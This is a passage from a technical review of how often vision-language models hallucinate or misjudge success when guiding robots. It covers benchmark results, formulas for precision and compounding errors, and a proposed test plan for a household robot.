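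- On VSI-Bench, the trained model scored 24.8%, below two of the three models in the comparison. The paper gives no score for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the effect of training is unknown.
- On OmniSpatial, the trained model scored as high as 75.0% in one category. But its scores (such as 42.86%, 66.67% and 75.00%) look like results from only a handful of questions each.

The overall gain on MMSI-Bench is small, and 29.6% is still close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Training on frame pairs evidently doesn't improve spatial understanding in general.

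The method also worked less well on InternVL3-8B, whose scores rose from 47.1–51.0% to 53.9–63.5%. Yang and colleagues had less time to tune this run, so these results probably understate what the method can do.

### Newer models and small changes

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar task. Its benchmark, RoboPulse, has 1,800 pairs of moments from robot and human recordings. Half show progress and half show the reverse. The table gives accuracy by the size of the change.

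| Model | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 51% | 62% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 80% | 85% | 85% |

On the smallest changes, the two general-purpose models did about as well as guessing. Robo-Dopamine, which was trained on robot recordings to estimate progress, did much better. But the test may favor it, because one of its developers also worked on RoboPulse and the benchmark uses Robo-Dopamine's method of measuring the distance between frames. Ji and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for progress and regress, so their results don't show whether the models are biased toward the second frame.

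A follow-up, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), measures progress and regress separately. People watched 700 recordings and marked 2,244 stretches in which the robot was moving toward its goal or away from it. When models compared neighboring frames, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized progress 71% of the time and regress 29% of the time. The rates were 37% and 15% for GPT-5.4, and 38% and 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

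Most of the errors behind these low scores for regress seem to come from not choosing an answer rather than from a bias toward reporting progress. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.4 answered neither progress nor regress for roughly 60% of the comparisons, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for about a quarter. Gemini reported progress in about 30% of the comparisons in which the robot was regressing, which is a substantial error rate but far from always picking the later frame. Many neighboring frames one second apart may show no visible change, and declining to choose between them is then reasonable.

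Robo-Dopamine recognized 92% of the progress but only 50% of the regress, so training on robot recordings doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues present it as a strength that their model's progress signal rises more steadily over a video than that of VLAC, an earlier reward model. A steady rise is correct when the robot never slips, but a model that always favored the later frame would produce one too. A video in which the robot drops the mug would be a much better test.

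### Failed attempts judged as successes

Many systems ask a model to judge whether the whole attempt succeeded, rather than to compare frames. The most dangerous error is then a false success, where the model judges a failed attempt successful. The false-success rate is the share of failed attempts misjudged in this way. It is a false-positive rate, like the share of absent objects that a model reports as present.

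Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.77 is compatible with a false-success rate anywhere from 0% to 46%, depending on how the errors are split between successes and failures.

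One of the sources, REFLECT, consists of 30 recordings of a robot arm failing at kitchen tasks. Because all of them are failures, its results do give false-success rates.

| Model | False-success rate on REFLECT | Balanced accuracy on the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 43% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27% | 0.75 |
| RoboReward-8B | 100% | 0.62 |
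| RoboFAC-7B | 0% | 0.51 |

With only 30 recordings, these rates are rough. In another run of the same study, Gemini's rate was 43% and Gemma's was 37%, which nearly erases the difference between them. RoboFAC-7B's perfect result is uninformative because the model answers "failure" to almost everything. RoboReward-8B has the opposite problem on these recordings, although it had the lowest scoring error of any model on its developers' own benchmark in *RoboReward* (2026). All five models trained to detect failures did at least slightly worse than the general models they were built from, so a good score on a developer's own data is weak evidence that a model will work well on other robots.

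The models did best when success depended on an object moving visibly. On assembly tasks, where a part may look inserted without being fully seated, none scored above 0.60.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's reasoning. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty. Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl and judged the attempt a success. In another, the gripper appears to be holding some grapes in one camera's view, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma again answered "success". Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to "success" unless it finds proof of failure. They caution that this was an informal reading of a small share of the errors.

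Newer models do better, but their accuracy depends heavily on which recordings they are tested on. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) gave them four frames from each attempt. On 268 attempts by one type of low-cost robot arm, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 91.9%. On 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots, their scores fell to 77.8% and 73.9%. The score of Chen's own model, RoboJev-27B, fell from 95.2% to 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it was built from.

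Balanced accuracy again doesn't show the false-success rates. On the second set, RoboJev-27B tended to underestimate the chance of success, so its errors there may mostly be missed successes. Four frames can also miss a brief slip or spill. Chen set aside 65 of 200 videos from a third collection because a human viewer couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. A model that must answer "success" or "failure" can't mark such videos as unclear.

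### When the model judges its own work

A model that controls a robot also has to decide when to stop. In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models operated a simulated two-armed robot through a screen with camera views and arm controls. The model declares when it has finished, and a separate program checks whether the final scene satisfies the task's rule. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra completed about a quarter of the robot tasks.

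The tasks had unusual rules, such as stacking objects in a particular order. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of questions about these rules correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks, so misunderstanding the rules probably explains few of its failures. But the success rate doesn't show whether the model misjudged the scene or just controlled the arms badly. A tester could measure false successes by counting how many of the failed runs the model had declared finished.

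*WorldLeague* (2026) provides evidence that models can often see what went wrong. After 480 attempts at physical tasks, vision-language models answered questions about the starting scene, the final scene and what had happened in between. They made no measurable progress in about 366 of these attempts, but answered every question correctly after 249 (68%) of them. Answering specific questions about a scene may be easier than judging it overall.

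*D&A* (2026) uses this idea to reduce false reports of progress. Its prompt makes the model describe what happens in the video and define full success before giving a score. This resembles Yang and colleagues' first training stage but requires no training. The paper reports that the method matches or beats models trained specifically to provide rewards.

Navasardyan and colleagues changed the input instead. They had Gemini 3 Flash find the part of the picture needed to judge the outcome, then judge a cropped version. Cropping corrected 223 errors and introduced 160, raising balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. On REFLECT's 30 failures, however, the false-success rate rose from 43% to 50%, a difference of only two recordings. This result gives no evidence that cropping reduces the tendency to report success.

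## Estimating a robot's reliability from benchmark error rates

When a household robot reports a toaster on the counter, its owner needs to know how likely the report is to be true. For a longer job, the owner also needs to know how likely the robot is to finish without a serious mistake. Estimating either probability from a benchmark's error rates also requires knowing how often the robot looks for things that aren't there, whether its errors cluster, and how serious each kind of error is.

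### When most queries concern absent objects

POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often, but a robot looking for a mug might check the sink and several shelves before finding one, so most of its queries concern an object that isn't in view. The table applies two models' error rates on POPE's adversarial set, from the earlier comparison, to 1,000 robot queries, assuming the object is in view for one query in ten.

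| | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | PaliGemma-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.9% | 77.3% |
| False-positive rate | 33.7% | 5.2% |
| Correct "yes" answers (100 present objects) | 96 | 77 |
| False "yes" answers (900 absent objects) | 304 | 47 |
| Precision for the robot | 24% | 62% |
| Precision on POPE | 74% | 94% |

The general formula is:

Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of queries about objects that are present, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. If only one query in a hundred concerned a present object, and R and F stayed the same, precision would fall to about 3% for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and 13% for PaliGemma-3B.

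This calculation assumes that the robot's error rates match the benchmark's, but adversarial questions are harder than average. On POPE's random set, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO's false-positive rate was 7.1%, which would raise the precision from 24% to 60%. A robot's queries probably fall between the two sets in difficulty, since people tend to ask for objects that fit the setting, such as mugs in kitchens. Blurred or dim images could make the error rates worse than on either set.

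Some search systems are much worse at recognizing that a target is absent. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026), Paul, Butani and Martinson tested systems that search a robot's past observations using numerical representations of text or images. When the target was absent, these systems correctly reported no match at most 9% of the time, a false-positive rate of at least 91%. If one target in ten were present, their precision would be at most 11% even with perfect recall, compared with 10% for a system that always reports a match.

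The calculation also uses one error rate for every object, which can hide large differences between them. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) tested a vision-language model on 256 images taken from places a robot might stand. The model made no false reports on the 193 images without the target, but it missed the target in 21 of the 63 images that showed it (33%). It found an orange traffic cone in all 16 images that showed it, but missed a blue office chair two thirds of the time.

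### Errors over twenty decisions

Suppose a job requires 20 decisions and the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of 20 correct decisions, the error rate would have to be about 0.26%.

A 5% error rate means an average of one error per 20 decisions, whether or not the errors are independent. But if errors cluster, more jobs will be free of them than if they were independent. In an extreme case, a robot might get every decision wrong in one dark room and make no errors elsewhere. If 5% of its jobs were in that room, the other 95% would be error-free.

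An error doesn't always make a task fail. A robot that wrongly expects a mug in one cupboard can try the next, but one that puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove may not be able to undo the damage.

### Why a second look may repeat the error

Clustered errors also make repeated looks less useful. Suppose a model has a 10% false-positive rate. If its errors were independent, three looks at an absent object would all produce a false "yes" only 0.1% of the time. But if 8% of absent objects produced a false "yes" every time, perhaps because something similar was in view, and the remaining errors were random, all three looks would be wrong slightly more than 8% of the time.

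Real robots make such persistent errors. *RoboFind* (2026) describes a robot that finds personal belongings for people who are blind or have low vision. In six trials, it chose the wrong object even though the model directing it had output "stop" three times in a row. Another check, which compares the object's surroundings with the expected surroundings, reported a match all 12 times it ran, including once for the wrong chair, so those runs provide no evidence that it can reject a wrong object.

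*WildOS* (2026), a system for outdoor searches, combines evidence from several viewpoints, which helps with scattered errors. Its main remaining weakness is that the model can misclassify an object from many viewpoints.

Seeing the result of an action doesn't reliably correct a misreading. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested current models on interactive spatial puzzles, and perception errors still caused 85 of 129 failures when the models received visual feedback. The robot may need a different kind of evidence, such as a depth reading or the result of trying to touch the object.

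Missed detections can persist too. *Training-Free Multi-Agent Cooperative Embodied Search from Uncertain Vision-Language Priors* (Pu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that treats a model's guesses about unseen places as uncertain. But once a robot visits a viewpoint and doesn't detect the target, the planner treats the target as absent from that viewpoint. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, the model missed 28.6% of targets even in clear views, so a single missed detection by such a model is too little evidence to rule a place out.

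### Single-try accuracy and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. The benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated runs and the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest.

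These five models also scored 100% on a measure that gives credit for succeeding at least once in several attempts, so they evidently could answer the questions, but not reliably. The stricter score is more relevant for a robot that has to act on each answer.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. A household robot depends heavily on it, so the robot's consistency could be lower than the average across all questions.

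But 85.8% isn't an estimate of a robot's reliability. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong in four tries, which probably makes the test harder than everyday questions of the same kind. Each task is also a single exchange, so the test doesn't measure how an early mistake affects later decisions.

### Invented targets on a walking robot

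In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence linking hallucinations to a robot's success. They used a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner. LLaVA-1.5-7B took the camera image as input and named one or more objects for the robot to walk toward. A separate detector located them, and a planner chose a route.

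The researchers counted "unsupported targets", which are objects the model named that the system could not find in the current scene. They ran the robot with the ordinary model and again with a method for reducing hallucinations. The method measures how widely the model's attention spreads across different kinds of things in the image when it names an object:

SAE = −(1 / log |C|) × Σ p(c) log p(c)

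Here |C| is the number of kinds of thing, such as sofa or floor, and p(c) is the share of attention on kind c. SAE is 0 if all the attention is on one kind and 1 if it is spread evenly. Invented objects tended to have higher SAE. The method adjusts the parts of the model whose attention is most scattered, without retraining the model.

| Task | Version | Unsupported targets per run | Success rate |
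|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one object | Ordinary model | 0.92 | 66.7% |
| Reach one object | With adjustment | 0.25 | 91.7% |
| Reach two objects in order | Ordinary model | 1.58 | 41.7% |
| Reach two objects in order | With adjustment | 0.63 | 75.0% |

With the adjustment, the robot hallucinated fewer targets and succeeded more often. But the adjustment could also have helped in other ways, such as by making the model better at choosing the right real object. The unadjusted system often stopped early on the two-object task after missing the first target, so failures came from missed targets as well as hallucinated ones.

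The sample may also be smaller than it seems. Song and colleagues ran 12 versions of each task ten times, for 120 runs per setting. All four success rates are exact twelfths (8, 11, 5 and 9 out of 12), which would be unlikely if the ten runs of each version varied independently. If the outcome depended almost entirely on the version, the effective sample was closer to 12 than 120, and chance could explain either improvement in success.

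The same adjustment raised the model's average POPE accuracy from 84.7% to 88.8% and its F1 from 85.2% to 89.1%. Those figures imply that its false-positive rate fell from about 19% to 14%, a reduction of about a quarter. On the robot, unsupported targets fell by 60% to 73%. CHAIRi fell from 13.6% to 5.9%, a 57% reduction, which is closer to the robot's result. This may be because the robot's model names targets freely instead of answering yes/no questions, but one model and one method aren't enough to establish a pattern.

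### Maps and decisions during an evacuation

A robot also has to remember and use what it saw. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 simulated buildings. During an evacuation alarm, each model explored the rooms, listed the objects it found and chose the safest room for people to gather in. The table shows results for five models when an outside program stored their notes.

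| Model | Objects seen | Seen objects recorded correctly | Map entries that are true | Factual claims that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57% | 77% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 59% | 64% | 68% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 38% | 59% | 69% | 77% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48% | 49% | 15% | 67% |

False map entries include invented objects, duplicates and real objects placed in the wrong room. The last column covers the reasons each model gave for choosing a room. Gemini 4 Argon made the best maps but had the lowest share of correct claims, so a low error rate at one stage doesn't guarantee a low rate at the next.

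Some failures would not appear in any test on fixed images. With stored notes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each stopped exploring too early in 74% of runs. Without notes, both models explored more but forgot more. Claude recorded 55% of the objects it saw and kept 76% of those, so its final map contained about 43% of the objects it saw.

Language priors also affected the decisions. La Malfa and colleagues swapped the names of the chosen room and another room in the model's notes, leaving the recorded objects and doors unchanged. The three closed models switched to the room that now had the chosen room's original name in 22% of cases on average, compared with 5% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The open models did so in 33% of cases, compared with 9%. Only Gemini 4 Argon showed no such effect.

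The share of seen objects that models recorded correctly also fell in near darkness, by 28 percentage points for open models and 31 for closed ones. A tester who uses only well-lit pictures would miss this drop.

The scores may understate what these models can do, because the researchers turned reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon. The robot was simulated, so nobody's safety depended on its choices.

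### Warnings before a collision

When dangerous situations are rare, a model can have high accuracy even if it never recognizes one. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had three open models classify 34,912 frames from recordings of moving robots as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only 4.06% of the frames were unsafe, meaning the robot had touched something or was extremely close to it.

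The best accuracy was 73.4%, but answering "safe" every time would have scored 71.6%. Across all 96 combinations of model and input, the models recognized at most 1.06% of unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419.

The models didn't necessarily call the rest safe. A model could have recognized the danger but answered "potentially unsafe", because the labels depended on exact distances, such as 0.35 meters for one robot, that the prompt didn't give.

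Farooq and colleagues therefore also checked whether "potentially unsafe" came early enough to be useful. The minimum warning time was:

Required time = reaction time + braking time + safety margin

Braking time is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration. If a robot moves at 1 meter per second and slows by 0.5 meters per second each second, it needs two seconds to stop. With half a second each for reaction and margin, the warning has to come at least three seconds before the danger. Farooq and colleagues also allowed a warning to come at most five seconds earlier than this minimum, so in this example a warning would count as actionable if it came three to eight seconds ahead.

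Two versions of InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 unsafe events in the recordings (97.7%). But most warnings came too early, and no version of any model gave an actionable warning for more than 19 events (22.1%).

The 97.7% figure has the same weakness as recall on POPE, because a model that always answered "potentially unsafe" would give some warning before every event. Its operator would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The study also tested only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and used recordings, so no robot slowed down in response to a warning.

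### Whether hallucination scores predict success

None of this shows that a score on POPE, HallusionBench or a similar benchmark predicts how often a robot will succeed. A good test would measure the hallucination rates of many models and run them all on the same robot and tasks. Song and colleagues compared only two versions of one model.

Their experiments also show that a hallucination score can improve while a model becomes less useful. When they made their adjustment slightly stronger, CHAIRi fell from 5.9% to 2.0%, but the share of objects present that the model named also fell, from 68.2% to 37.8%. A robot with that setting would invent few targets but overlook most real ones. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar problem with HEAL's robot plans, which can avoid hallucination and still be wrong.

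Researchers have compared other kinds of scores with robot performance, with mixed results:

- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, trained a range of vision-language models to control simulated robots. Starting from a vision-language model worked better than training from scratch, but its general ability was a poor predictor of success. Improving a model on related skills, such as pointing or judging depth, didn't reliably help either.
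- *Robobench* (2025) compared eight models' scores on tests for robotics with their later success in two simulators. The scores were informative, but different skills mattered in each simulator.
- *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) compared scores and success across 14 manipulation tasks. Success tracked how well a model generated spatial information for the robot, but not how well it answered questions.
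- *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a different kind of measure, calculated without running the robot, and success on real robots. The correlation and its p-value of 0.041 fit a sample of only five robot policies.

The first two studies trained models further to produce movements, which could weaken any link between the models' original scores and the robots' performance. A hallucination score might be a better predictor of performance when a robot uses the model's answers directly, as in Song and colleagues' system.

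Perception errors cause some robot failures. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), a robot failed to find its target in 36 of 66 trials; 15 of those failures were false positives and 14 were searches that ran out of time. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), 115 of 600 simulated searches ended with a wrong target estimate or none, the largest group of failures. The system had the right location in 421 of its 422 successes, which is expected because a robot can hardly reach an object if it has the wrong location.

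These studies show that fewer false reports would probably help a robot, but not how many more tasks it would finish if its POPE score rose by five points.

### A test plan for one household robot

An owner or developer can get a better estimate of a robot's reliability by testing it in the home where it will work. For example, if the robot fetches things in a kitchen and living room, and its model checks whether the object is in view before the robot moves, they can test that check in those rooms.

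The tester first logs the robot's queries for two weeks and checks by hand what fraction are about an object that is present. This fraction is π in the precision formula. The tester then runs the following tests with the robot's own camera at its normal height, in daylight and in the evening.

| Test | Items | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 450 matched pairs: 30 objects in 15 arrangements each, photographed with and without the object | False reports and misses, overall and for each object |
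| Hidden objects | 60 scenes with the object in a closed cupboard or behind something | How often the robot searches before giving up |
| Positions | 250 pictures for each relation the robot uses, with mirrored, swapped and blank-image controls | Share right in all versions with a known answer, and how often the model names a position for a blank image |
| Order | 100 pairs of frame sets, one that shows the order and one that doesn't | Share of pairs with both answers right |
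| Whole jobs | 100 possible jobs and 50 impossible ones | Successes, false claims of success, and correct and unnecessary refusals |

About half of the absent objects should be plausible in the scene, such as a toaster on a kitchen counter. Two people should label every item independently, and the tester should check each apparent failure before counting it. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes an agent that correctly stopped in front of a television, but the benchmark marked it wrong because that television was missing from the labels.

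**Sample size.** The number of independent items needed for a margin of error d is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of ±2 points, n is about 456, so the presence test has 450 pairs. If the robot completes 80% of the 100 possible jobs, the margin is about ±8 points.

Photographing the same scene from several angles is a weaker substitute for new scenes. With m pictures per scene and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the effective sample is:

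Effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the tester took 90 scenes from five angles each and ρ were 0.5, the 450 pictures would give only as much information as 150 independent ones. The margin at a 5% error rate would then be ±3.5 percentage points. Errors may also cluster by object, so the results apply mainly to the 30 objects in the test.

The tester should ask each presence question four times, twice in the original wording and twice reworded, and report how often all four answers are right. The repeats measure consistency but don't add to the sample size. In 50 of the scenes, the robot should also move and look again, to show how many false reports a second viewpoint corrects.

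**Costs.** False reports and misses need separate costs, because one may matter much more than the other:

Average cost per query = (1 − π) × F × cost of a false report + π × M × cost of a miss

M is the share of present objects the model misses. Suppose a false report wastes two minutes of the robot's time, and a miss makes a person spend five minutes looking for the object. Suppose also that one query in ten is about a present object, and that the two models in the first table keep their POPE error rates. Errors over 1,000 queries would then waste about 630 minutes with InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and 210 with PaliGemma-3B.

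InternVL2.5-26B-MPO becomes the better choice if the robot is checking for a hot pan left on the stove. If a miss counts as 100 lost minutes, the totals are about 1,010 minutes for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO and 2,360 for PaliGemma-3B. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO is better when a miss counts at least 14 times as much as a false report. If present and absent objects were equally common, as in POPE, that threshold would be only about 1.5 times.

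The tester should set the acceptable error rates before seeing the results, and repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt or camera. Even if the model made no false reports in 450 independent tests, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.7%. Showing that a rate is below the 0.26% needed for 20 reliable decisions would take about 1,170 independent tests without an error.
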